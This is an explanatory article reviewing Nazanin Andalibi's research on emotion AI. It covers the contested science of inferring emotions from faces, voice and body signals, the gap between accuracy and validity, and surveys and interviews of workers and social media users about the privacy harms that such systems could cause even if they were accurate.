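# Nazanin Andalibi on whether AI can infer emotions, and why accuracy would not settle the ethics

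## How Andalibi's papers describe the science behind emotion AI

Nazanin Andalibi is an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information. She works in human–computer interaction, the study of how people and computers affect each other. Much of her research is about emotion AI, software that purportedly infers a person's emotions or moods from data such as face, voice, text or body signals. She spent the spring of 2026 at Digital Futures, a Swedish research center. The center's profile of her, *Nazanin Andalibi* (2026), mentions a forthcoming book on AI systems that purportedly infer human affect, the psychologists' word for feeling in general.

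Andalibi has written most of her papers with colleagues. In these papers, they call the science behind emotion AI contested and argue that some of the technology's harms would remain even if it became accurate.

### From data to a decision

Emotion AI grew out of affective computing, a field that the engineer Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s to build machines that recognize human emotion and respond to it. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (2023), Boyd and Andalibi read 86 US patent applications for systems aimed at workers and job candidates. They recorded what data each system takes in, how its makers train it, what it outputs and how the output is used. Most emotion AI follows the same steps.

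Emotion AI analyzes recordings of people's voices, text, facial images or body signals. To build a system for a call center, developers gather example voice recordings and label each with the answer the system should learn to give. The examples may come from people in a natural setting, people reacting to a prompt, or actors. The developers then train a classifier, a program whose internal settings they adjust until its answers match the labels as often as possible. For each new call, the classifier uses the sound of the agent's voice to produce a category such as "angry", or a score, and a manager or another program acts on it. Boyd and Andalibi found patent applicants proposing actions as serious as hiring, firing and calling the police. In one patent, the inventors suggest that an employer could consult stored measures of stress, anger and disrespect when deciding whom to lay off. Most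 applicants described their training data vaguely or left it out.

Developers test a classifier on labeled examples held back from training. Its accuracy is the share of these examples for which its output matches the label. Accuracy is different from validity, which is whether the output measures the emotion it is supposed to measure.

Suppose observers label the emotions in 1,000 video clips of people at work, and the system gives the same label as the observers for 950 of them. Its developers could truthfully report 95% accuracy even if the observers were right about what the person felt in only 600 clips, because many of the people were smiling out of politeness. In that case, the system would be right in 650 clips if it was right in all 50 where it disagreed with the observers, and in 550 if the observers were right in all 50.

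Boyd and Andalibi make the same point in general terms, saying that an algorithm with zero error would have learned its imperfect training data perfectly. They quote accuracy rates of roughly 72% to 86% for a speech system on three benchmark datasets, and 87% to 96% for one that uses body movement. These rates measure agreement with labels, and Boyd and Andalibi expect them to be lower in real use because the test examples come from the same controlled collection as the training data.

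What an accuracy score means depends on where the labels came from. If the labels are the instructions given to actors, a high score means that the software can identify the emotion an actor was asked to play. Self-reports come closer to felt emotion, though people can misjudge or hide what they feel. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) cite a workplace study in which leading emotion measures did not match what workers reported. The benchmark *EmoNet-Face* (2025) is a more extreme case because its images are AI-generated. Annotators rated what the people in the images appeared to be feeling, and were told to trust their first impressions and not to worry much about being right. Developers can compute a system's accuracy against these ratings, but the people pictured do not exist, so they have no feelings against which to check the ratings.

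### Two theories of emotion

Whether observers' labels are a good stand-in for feelings depends partly on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. Basic emotion theory, most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions are universal and that each has a characteristic expression. Its proponents think emotions such as fear and anger evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with recurring problems like danger and conflict. On this view, a frightened face is part of the fear, and people in very different cultures can recognize it. Proponents acknowledge that people mask their feelings, and explain this by display rules, the norms each culture teaches about who may show which emotions to whom.

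Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from the variety in how people express emotion. Angry people may scowl, cry, go quiet or smile, and people also scowl when they are only concentrating. Barrett proposes that the brain builds each instance of emotion as it happens, from the situation, signals from the body and learned concepts. On this view, "anger" names a group of varied instances with no single facial or bodily signature. Emotions are as real in this theory as in Ekman's, but an observer needs more than the face to identify them.

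Under the first theory, better cameras and more examples could make it possible to detect fear from faces, at least when people are not hiding their feelings. Under the second, more pictures of faces will not be enough, though knowing the context and the particular person might help.

Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, describe two other views of emotion. The dimensional view places emotions as points in a continuous space, according to how pleasant the emotion is and how aroused the person is. The interactionist view, from sociology, treats emotions as cultural and communicative.

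### The history from James to Ekman

The fullest account of how these ideas reached software is in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Andalibi co-wrote and that mainly reports a survey. It starts with the American philosopher William James, who argued in 1884 that an emotion follows from the body's reaction to an event, so that trembling comes before fear. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, and the philosopher John Dewey later merged the two into the James–Lange theory. According to Corvite and colleagues, Dewey got both theories wrong by treating emotions as categories with distinct physiological states, when he should have been talking about instances.

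If each instance of anger has its own bodily state, two angry people may have little in common physically, but if all anger shares one, a machine can be built to look for it. Corvite and colleagues say that Ekman built on such biological assumptions when he studied faces across cultures and arrived at six universal emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They write that most emotion AI sorts people into these categories and so carries on both Ekman's universalism and the James–Lange theory.

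There are two reasons to be careful with this account. First, for the part about Dewey, Corvite and colleagues rely on a book by Barrett and an article she wrote with Maria Gendron. Barrett may well be right about Dewey, but she is also the best-known opponent of basic emotion theory, with which the account ends. Second, they date that theory to 1999, the year of a handbook chapter by Ekman. His cross-cultural work on faces was in print by 1971, and Sedenberg and Chuang (2017), in *Smile for the Camera*, cite a 1992 article called "An Argument for Basic Emotions."

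Andalibi has also co-written a different account. *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition* (Roemmich and Andalibi, 2021) traces the ideas from James and Charles Darwin to Ekman, without including Dewey. Darwin already regarded emotions as universal and discrete. If Ekman took the idea from him, then emotion AI's categories did not come from Dewey's mistake, and the case against them has to rest on evidence about faces and feelings.

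### Whether most systems still use the six categories

Corvite and colleagues write "most" without giving a count of systems to support it, and Boyd and Andalibi also use the word. Grill and Andalibi call the categorical view the most widely used but add that the dimensional view is also popular, so even in 2022 the six emotions were not the only model in use.

The claim is harder to defend as it stands for 2025 and 2026. The annotators for *EmoNet-Face* could give several emotions to one face and rate the strength of each from 0 to 7. Örebro University's *Does AI help us understand human emotions?* (2026) describes research by the computer scientist Eduardo Gutierrez Maestro, who wants systems to allow for mixed emotions and context. He points out that a comedy feels different after bad news. A general-purpose language model can answer with any emotion word. None of this shows what share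 of commercial products has moved beyond six categories. Some vendors may well still sell systems that use six, and nobody seems to have published a recent count.

Emotion AI has also inherited the assumption that each example has a correct label that outsiders can supply, and this assumption looks more durable than Ekman's list. Ohman and Koufakou (2026) observe in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that most systems for analyzing text still assume "gold" labels, usually settled by majority vote among annotators, and treat disagreement as noise. A developer who replaces Ekman's six categories with forty but keeps the assumption of a correct label still has the same problem of validity.

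### The comparison with physiognomy

Corvite and colleagues compare emotion AI to two discredited practices: physiognomy, which judged character from facial features, and phrenology, which judged it from the shape of the skull. Both served racist and misogynist ends. They take the comparison from Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson, who wrote about "physiognomic artificial intelligence" in 2021, and from Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest, who published a comment in 2022 on research that measured trustworthiness. Stark and Hutson object that physiognomic AI uses people's bodies or behavior to infer or create hierarchies among them, including hierarchies of character and future prospects.

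The comparison with physiognomy fits some systems better than others. Physiognomists claimed to read lasting character from fixed features, and trustworthiness, the subject of Spanton and Guest's comment, is also a trait. Basic emotion theorists instead read a passing state from a movement. But some workplace systems go beyond passing states. The patent that mentions layoffs also lists "negative attitude to work" among the things its system measures, which is closer to a judgment of the employee than to a reading of a mood.

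### "Contested", from 2020 to 2026

Andalibi usually describes the science as contested, and this position has changed less than her wording, which has become more cautious. *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020) opens by stating that algorithms "recognize, infer, and harvest emotions", as though the ability were settled. Yet its review of earlier work cites critics who see no scientific evidence that facial movements readily reveal a person's emotional state, and adds that other researchers disagree. By 2022 Grill and Andalibi were writing of technologies "promising to infer" emotions, and *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (2024) defines emotion AI as AI that "claims to infer emotional states".

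The firmest statements date from 2023. Boyd and Andalibi write that classifying emotion from facial expressions is unreliable. Corvite and colleagues call the technology "inherently limited" in accounting for the full complexity of emotion, and mention that some scholars think making it accurate and unbiased is impossible. Neither claim means that emotion AI can never work, because the first is only about faces, and software could be useful without capturing emotion in full.

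Andalibi's later articles for general readers leave open whether emotion AI can measure emotions. In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), she considers what follows for workers if the systems work as claimed and if they do not. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), written for the magazine Interactions, she says that whether the technology measures emotions "remains controversial and contested."

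Andalibi, Stark and colleagues (2024), in *What should we do with Emotion AI?*, report the claim that emotion AI "does not and cannot work" as other people's opinion. The paper is a short proposal for a conference panel. Stark is a critic of the technology, while Picard, Daniel McDuff of Google and Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California build it or do research to advance it. The sixth author, the design researcher Noura Howell, was to moderate. All six put their names to a summary saying that emotion AI systems have adopted basic emotion theory, that many have criticized the theory, and that a review by Barrett and colleagues found scientific weaknesses. But a panel proposal is not a joint verdict, and they may have weighed these points differently. McDuff and Picard had already raised concerns in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*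 (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021), warning with their co-authors that people now using these tools often do not know their limitations.

Andalibi and her co-authors cite the psychological evidence but do not test it. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 social media users, Roemmich and Andalibi also interviewed 13, and Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 workers. Boyd and Andalibi read patents, and Corvite and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 adults. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) used other researchers' literature on privacy in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*. These are sensible ways to learn what inventors promise and what people fear, but none compares a system's output with what someone felt. For evidence on that question, Andalibi and her co-authors cite psychologists, above all the 2019 review by Barrett and four colleagues.

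## What experiments show about reading emotions from faces and behavior

Andalibi and her co-authors rely mainly on the review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak, who work in psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Barrett and her colleagues test what they call the "common view", the belief that each of Ekman's six emotions has its own facial expression, so that an observer can tell what someone feels from their face. They associate this view with a simplified version of basic emotion theory and say they are not judging the theory itself. Some technology companies had adopted the common view. Microsoft, for example, advertised software for detecting emotions that it said were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions."

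Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face. For anger and scowling, reliability means that people usually scowl when they are angry, and specificity means that they rarely scowl when they are not. Generalizability means that both hold across settings and cultures. Validity requires evidence that the people who scowl really are angry. Almost no study addresses validity, because researchers have no objective test for anger. They have to rely on what participants report, what observers judge, or what a situation would normally make people feel.

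The review judges reliability using thresholds adapted from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. The evidence is strong if people make the expected face at least 70% of the time, moderate between 40% and 70%, and weak between 20% and 40%. A rate below 20% does not support the common view. The review covers the faces people make separately from how observers interpret them, since observers could all agree about a face and still be wrong.

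### The faces people make

In a typical experiment, researchers show participants something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, and ask them how they feel. Trained coders then record which facial muscles moved. They use the Facial Action Coding System, which describes movements such as a lowered brow without interpreting them.

The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis of 47 such studies, with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. In studies that measured the strength of both the face and the emotion, the average correlation was 0.32. A later update with 76 studies gave similar averages of 22% and 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of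 the time when they are angry. Most of the studies did not record how often people made the same faces without feeling the emotion, so the review has no overall figure for specificity.

Happy people do not always smile, even just after a victory. In one field study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with someone. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interaction with the audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

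Babies are a useful test because they cannot yet hide their feelings to be polite. When researchers held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, 24% made the expected angry face, while 54% made the face that supposedly expresses surprise. When the babies saw a masked stranger, 13% made the fearful face and 37% the joyful one. The researchers had to assume what the babies felt, so some may have found the mask funny. In another study, older children filmed at home scowled in 16% of situations that the researchers classed as anger, but raised their voices in 42%.

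People blind from birth, who have never seen anyone else's expressions, made spontaneous faces about as varied as those of sighted people, and neither group made the expected faces reliably. When researchers asked both groups to pose the expressions of negative emotions, sighted people did better, which suggests that people partly learn these poses by sight. The reviewers found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotions in small-scale, remote societies, so claims that people everywhere make the same faces lacked their most important test.

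Posed faces fit the common view much better. Students in Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed broadly similar faces for anger, fear and surprise. People in many countries seem to share an idea of what an angry face looks like, even though they do not usually make that face when they are angry. Emotion AI trained on actors' posed faces could therefore learn this shared idea and still do badly at recognizing real anger.

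### The faces people recognize

The best evidence for the common view comes from studies of how people interpret faces. A 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 articles, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Participants matched faces from their own culture to the expected emotions with strong reliability, and faces from other cultures with moderate reliability.

But about 95% of these studies used posed faces, and about 95% asked participants to choose an emotion from a short list. A participant who sees a scowl and has only six emotions to choose from cannot answer "concentrating". Participants can also find the expected answer by elimination, especially if happiness is the only pleasant option. When researchers let people use their own words, agreement fell to weak-to-moderate levels.

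The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, called smiling faces happy 44% of the time and scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly expresses fear as a threat.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. Some critics of emotion AI quote only the second part of this conclusion. Both parts can be true, because a system can do better than chance and still be wrong most of the time.

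### How much a scowl reveals

Here is an example with invented numbers, although the first is close to Barrett's average. Suppose that people scowl in 25% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments, and that they are angry 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 moments, 500 are angry and 125 of those include a scowl. The other 9,500 moments include 950 scowls. The chance that a scowling person is angry is therefore:

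125 / (125 + 950) ≈ 12%

The scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the probability of anger from 5% to 12%. But software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about seven times out of eight, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

Greater reliability alone would not make a scowl a good indicator of anger. If people scowled every time they were angry, and still scowled in 10% of other moments, a scowl would indicate anger only 34% of the time. Specificity matters more when an emotion is rare. If people scowled in 25% of angry moments, as in the original example, they could scowl in only about one in 700 other moments for a scowl to indicate anger 90% of the time.

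Context changes the starting probability. Suppose a manager has just turned down an employee's request for a raise, and 40% of employees are angry in that situation. With the original scowling rates, a scowl raises the probability of anger to about 63%. Most of the increase from 5% comes from knowing that the request was turned down. Context can also change the scowling rates. If the meeting is tense enough that 20% of the employees who are not angry scowl too, the probability of anger after a scowl falls to 45%.

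### Professional actors and babies at home

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Tuan Le Mau, Barrett and five colleagues tested the effect of context. They used 604 photographs from two books in which professional actors respond to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. The researchers sorted the scenarios into 13 emotions using ratings from 839 people who did not see the faces. Another 842 people rated the faces alone, and 845 rated faces with their scenarios. Each person rated about 30 items.

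Three experts coded the actors' facial movements. The researchers then scored how closely each face matched the expected one. They doubled the number of movements the two faces shared and divided by the total number in both. If each face had four movements and they shared two, the score would be 4/8, or 0.5. Only awe, fear, happiness and surprise had typical scores that reached 0.4, which the researchers counted as moderate. The result for awe was based on two photographs. The 0.4 threshold is debatable because it comes from research on how often people agree about a face, while the score measures how much two faces overlap.

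The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls came in scenarios about something else. A scowl therefore looks far more informative here than in the invented example. But about a fifth of the scenarios were about anger, and in a workplace where people are angry less often, a smaller share of scowls would express anger.

When people saw a face with its scenario, their ratings reflected both but followed the scenario more closely. Their ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The study shows how skilled performers portray emotions in still photographs, but it has no data on what the performers felt.

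Katie Hoemann, the study's second author, has since co-led research on the faces that babies see in daily life. Her team analyzed monthly, hour-long home recordings of babies aged 6 to 17 months, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* (2026). They looked for exact matches to the faces that basic emotion theorists have proposed as universal. The happy face was the most common, but it appeared only 12% of the time that a baby could see a full face. This makes it less likely that babies learn about emotions mainly from clear, often repeated expressions. The figure covers all the time a face was in view, whatever the adult felt, so it does not show how often happy adults smile.

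### Errors in the software

Emotion AI that works from faces has to detect facial movements before it can interpret them, and it can make errors at this step too. According to Barrett and colleagues, the best programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that used everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Current programs may well detect movements more accurately, but most of the alarms in the scowl example were false even though it assumed perfect detection.

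Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. These results apply to the 2018 products, and current systems could be better or worse.

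### The case for richer expressions

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner responded to the review in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They argue that research has concentrated too much on six emotions and their stereotypical facial expressions. They want researchers to also measure the voice, head and body, to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile or a sympathetic sound.

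Both groups think that facial movements carry information, and neither thinks that each emotion has exactly one face. The review quotes Keltner on that point. The groups disagree about how much structure researchers will find beyond the six faces. Keltner, Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks later proposed that emotional experience blends more than 20 kinds of emotion without sharp boundaries, and that categories such as anger are fundamental to it. In Barrett's theory, such categories have no fixed signature in the face or body. Hume AI, a company that sells software for analyzing audio, features the Keltner, Cowen and Brooks proposal on its website and has a commercial interest in its being right.

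*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) is the most relevant evidence for Cowen and Keltner's side because it compares faces with self-reports. Researchers recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked participants what they had felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings, a much richer result than the six-face model would suggest. This result is also compatible with the review, because a movement can predict a feeling across thousands of people and still leave much doubt about any one of them. The study found "massive individual differences in experience."

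Another study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. This finding is about how people interpret faces and cannot show whether their interpretations are right.

The number of emotions researchers find also depends on their method. As *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) explains, Cowen and Keltner began with a list of 34 emotions, searched for videos meant to provoke them, and asked viewers to choose from the same 34. Barrett and others have objected that Cowen and Keltner's statistical method favors the starting categories.

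### Whether machine learning can settle the debate

In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), Barrett explains why machine learning has not provided a neutral way to decide which emotions exist. The article mentions that in 2005 emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The software could only divide her expression among the categories it had.

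In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020), Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett, used data on the brain, the body and reported experience to compare two kinds of program. A supervised program, like most emotion AI, learns from labeled examples. An unsupervised program groups similar examples without labels. If anger were a natural grouping in the data, an unsupervised program should find it. A supervised program's success would not show that the grouping is natural, because people supplied the categories.

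The actor study included a test of this kind. The researchers grouped the scenarios by their full pattern of emotion ratings rather than by a single emotion, and chose the grouping in which the actors' faces were most consistent. Of the 80 resulting groups, 34 had at least moderately consistent faces. Only one of the 34 had faces that resembled a single proposed expression, the one for fear, and another had faces that resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. But many of the groups were small, and some of the most consistent had only two to four faces.

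In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), Barrett's group also reanalyzed data from Cowen and Keltner's videos and from a related brain study. As the title suggests, they are concerned that a researcher's theory can influence what the data seem to show.

### Voice, text and the body

Andalibi's papers also cover systems that use voice, text and body signals, and a review of research on faces cannot show whether those systems work. The criticism applies best to body signals, which Barrett and colleagues discuss briefly. Meta-analyses of hundreds of experiments have found no pattern of bodily changes that identifies a particular emotion. Blood pressure may go up, go down or stay the same when someone is angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Individual studies often find patterns that distinguish emotions, but later studies do not reproduce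 them, even with the same methods.

A body signal that is hard to fake can still be ambiguous, since a racing heart could come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. Developers sometimes suggest that body signals are better evidence because people cannot easily fake them. DeGeurin (2025), in *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)*, describes a stretchy wearable from Penn State that its developers believe can detect emotions people hide.

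In some situations an observer may learn more from the voice than from the face, as with the children who shouted more often than they scowled. Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues, in *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization*, cite findings that people recognize at least 13 emotions in brief vocal sounds. Like the findings on faces, these mostly show that listeners agree on which emotion they hear. The call-center software in the patents Boyd and Andalibi studied has to interpret ordinary speech rather than brief sounds, and the speakers are employees whose job is to sound pleasant.

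In text, people can write that they are furious, but when they don't state their emotions, readers often disagree about what they felt. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that some of this disagreement would remain however many annotators a developer hired, and that a system's high confidence does not show that it has found the meaning of a particular message. The paper cites research in which language models reproduced people's emotion labels but not the uncertainty behind them. This adds to the case against "gold" labels, but because the labels come from readers, it does not show how often the models are wrong about the writer.

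Self-reports are a better test, and a 2026 pilot study used them both as input and as the outcome to predict. Northeastern University's *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026) describes how the psychologist Joshua Curtiss asked 34 people with diagnosed emotional disorders to rate their feelings five times a day for two weeks. Models fitted to each person outperformed group averages. This supports the idea that emotion AI needs information about the individual, but these models had the advantage of participants' own reports, which a camera lacks.

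Multimodal systems combine several signals, which in principle can help a lot. In the invented example, suppose people also raise their voices in 40% of angry moments and 5% of others. If scowling and raising one's voice were otherwise unrelated, seeing both would raise the probability of anger from 5% to 51%. In practice, the two often share a cause other than anger. Someone struggling to hear a caller on a bad line may scowl and speak loudly without being angry, and a system that treated these as independent signs would overestimate the probability of anger.

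## What people subject to emotion AI say about accuracy and error

In Andalibi's own studies, people describe what they expect emotion AI to do to them. Their answers can show which harms they fear and whether those fears depend on the software being wrong, but not how often the software harms anyone. The most detailed evidence comes from the workplace survey that Corvite and colleagues analyzed.

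### The workplace survey

Corvite and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for finding survey respondents. They started with 300 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race or ethnicity. They then recruited 455 more who were people of color, transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness, and randomly selected 109 of their responses. After they removed blank, insincere and duplicate responses, 395 people remained, 289 from the representative sample and 106 from the additional one.

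The additional sample brought in people whom a representative sample of 300 would barely include, such as non-binary people, who made up 34 of the 395. But because of it, percentages of the 395 are not estimates for the US population. They aren't estimates for US workers either. Andalibi calls the participants workers in her article for The Conversation, but at most 237 of them had jobs, and 100 were outside the paid workforce.

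Each participant read 28 vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations in which an employer used a computer program to detect the participant's emotional state, either from speech and writing or from facial expressions. The employer had one of 14 purposes, such as noticing when employees need support, diagnosing mental illness early or assessing performance. Participants rated how comfortable they would be, then described in their own words any benefits or risks they saw and any parts of their identity that had affected their comfort. Corvite and colleagues analyzed only these written answers.

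The vignettes described 14 possible benefits and no risks, so participants who saw no benefit had rejected all 14 suggestions. The vignettes also presented the program as able to detect emotions, so participants who worried about errors raised the problem themselves. Six of the 14 purposes mentioned mental health or mental illness, which probably helps explain why so many answers are about employers learning of an illness, or imagining one, and so few are about ordinary moods.

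To count the themes in the answers, five researchers first read 50 of them and noted what came up. Andalibi grouped their notes into a codebook, and three of the researchers refined it on 35 more answers. Two then coded the same 20 answers separately and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.85 for concerns and 0.735 for benefits, so the counts of concerns are somewhat more dependable. The two researchers divided up the remaining answers.

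About 32% of participants saw no benefit to themselves. Almost as many, 31%, thought that emotion AI could help employers notice and support people with health problems, often on the condition that the employer cared about them. Participants who mentioned benefits also described risks. These were the main concerns:

| Concern | Share of the 395 participants | Does it require an error? |
|---|---|---|
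| Loss of privacy | 50.9% | No |
| Wrong inferences that employers accept at face value | 36% | Yes |
| Unjust decisions about jobs, benefits or promotions | 33.4% | No, but errors could cause them |
| Emotions are none of the employer's business | 20% | No |
| More power for employers | 19.7% | No |
| Bias against marginalized groups | 15.9% | No, but errors could cause it |
| Worse performance at work | 8.1% | No |

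One person could raise several concerns, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The survey had no question about whether each concern depended on an error. The last column shows only whether the harm could happen even if the software were always right.

Corvite and colleagues also report that 71.7% of the participants who saw no benefit had a marginalized identity. Marginalized people may have made up a similar share of the whole sample, so this figure doesn't show that they were more skeptical than others. The definition of a marginalized identity also varies. In one place it covers people of color, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness, and in another it includes women, who were about half of the participants.

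### Fear of errors and fear of exposure

The participants' remarks show why it matters to distinguish errors from correct inferences. One man worried that an employer might think an employee was suicidal because "a system saw them make a weird facial expression." Software that made no such mistakes would remove this worry.

More accurate software would not have reassured a woman with several mental health conditions. She wrote that employers discriminate against people with such conditions even though it is illegal, and added, "I can't afford to take that chance." Corvite and colleagues interpret this as a fear that the software would be right about her. Another woman worried both that the software might be inaccurate and that it could make people "aware of their true emotions at an inconvenient setting."

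Privacy concerns can arise whether or not the software is accurate. An employer who records workers' faces all day intrudes on them even if the software's guesses are worthless, but the employer learns what they feel only if the guesses are right. The 51% figure combines both kinds of concern. One participant wrote that simply knowing about the analysis would "ironically have a negative effect on my mental health", which could happen whatever the software concluded.

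The survey gives good evidence that people expect harms that even accurate software could cause. It gives much weaker evidence about whether more accurate software would worry them more or less, because the vignettes did not vary the program's accuracy. A future survey could tell half its participants that the software is usually right and the other half that it is often wrong, and compare their answers.

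### Hiding feelings and refusing to take part

Some participants described what they would do if their employer used emotion AI. About 7.6% said they would change how they behaved, and 3.5% said they would refuse, by quitting, turning down a job or withholding consent. None of the open questions asked about this, so these figures include only people who raised it themselves, and many more might do the same. But saying one would quit is easier than quitting, and Corvite and colleagues point out that many people could not afford to.

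One participant said she would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state. A disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", which meant acting in ways that other people consider normal, even when alone in the office. These are examples of emotional labor, a term the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced in 1983 for the work of managing the feelings one shows in order to meet other people's expectations. Emotional labor could also make the software less accurate, because a smile is a poorer sign of happiness if workers smile because they are on camera.

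Roemmich and colleagues looked at this more closely in interviews with 15 US workers. Six knew their employers had used emotion AI on them, and their accounts are the closest these studies come to firsthand experience. With the other nine, the interviewers started from monitoring the workers already knew about. If a workplace had video cameras, for example, they asked the worker to imagine that the cameras could also detect emotions. The interviewers avoided the words "AI", "surveillance" and "mental health" unless the worker used them first, and they left questions about privacy until the end.

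Even so, the workers saw emotion AI as a deep violation of their privacy. Roemmich and colleagues introduced the term "emotional privacy" for the control workers felt they would lose over whether others learn or infer their emotions. They also found that workers may use emotional labor, such as acting cheerful, to keep their real feelings private, and that an employer may use emotion AI to enforce that labor. In a poster about the study, Roemmich and colleagues give the example of workers who have to smile while feeling sad or upset.

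An employer who wants workers to smile only needs software that detects smiles, which is much easier than inferring emotions. The evidence against reading emotions from faces therefore offers little protection against this use. The interviews can't show how common this use is, and most of the workers were describing what they expected rather than what had happened to them.

### What social media users think about accuracy

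Grill and Andalibi asked about accuracy more directly. In the summer of 2019, they interviewed 13 US social media users for an average of 106 minutes each. Each person thought of an emotional experience, imagined having posted about it, and then imagined that the platform had used software to detect what they felt at the time. In some versions the post stated the emotion openly, and in others it only hinted at it or left it out. The participants were mostly young, educated women, and only one was a man. All had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year, so the study did not include people who keep their feelings off social media.

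The interviews were meant to bring out folk theories, the informal explanations people without technical training use to make sense of a system. Some participants assumed emotion AI must be accurate because companies have so much data, or because the technology is "smart". Others thought posts show too little of a person's life, or that people post to promote an image of themselves. One participant doubted that computers would do better than the people who build them, who often misread each other. These beliefs affect how people react to the software, though they are not evidence about the software itself. Someone who assumes it is accurate may not think to question its assessment of them.

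Several participants found the idea of accurate software more disturbing than that of inaccurate software. "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," one said. Another said that greater accuracy would "freak me out", though she would find the practice weird either way. Grill and Andalibi conclude that people can experience accurate inferences as a threat to their agency, meaning their control over their own feelings and choices.

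Some participants saw reasons to want accurate inferences. The participant who was more comfortable with inaccuracy also said that greater accuracy would probably make her more comfortable with advertising uses. She would welcome useful suggestions while planning a wedding, but would hate to see ads for engagement photographers after a breakup. She also thought it would be harmful for a company to push expensive products on people who felt vulnerable. A company would need fairly accurate software to find those people. Another participant generally preferred accurate inferences because she worried that software might take a snarky post about her child literally and treat her as a bad parent.

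Grill and Andalibi suggest that designers of emotion recognition should treat ambiguity and inaccuracy as desirable, since they can protect privacy and agency. The interviews support giving people more control over what a platform infers about them, but they offer weaker support for deliberate inaccuracy, which would leave the mother with the snarky post worse off.

One participant described a harm in which an app's prediction of how someone will feel comes true because the person trusts it. Suppose an app tells a teenager that she will be anxious tomorrow. She worries about it, becomes anxious and reports this to the app. The prediction now matches her self-report and counts as accurate, although the app may have had no insight into her feelings. A high accuracy score, even one based on self-reports, could therefore partly reflect the software's influence on people, though the interviews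 don't show that this happens.

Participants also wanted to know what data a platform used, what it had inferred about them and why. Several said that knowing this would let them decide what to post or whether to leave. One thought that companies could keep their algorithms secret as long as they made the purpose and the results public. Seeing the results would let people notice when the software was wrong about them. But one participant expected transparency to reduce their discomfort without removing it, and another pointed out that companies might not tell the truth.

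Andalibi and Buss found that social media users regard their emotions as intimate and open to manipulation, which fits these worries about accurate software. But this may not be independent support. Grill and Andalibi say their interviews were part of a larger project, and two other papers, Andalibi and Buss's and Roemmich and Andalibi's, also report 13 interviews each. All three papers may well be about the same 13 people.

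### Health care and other settings

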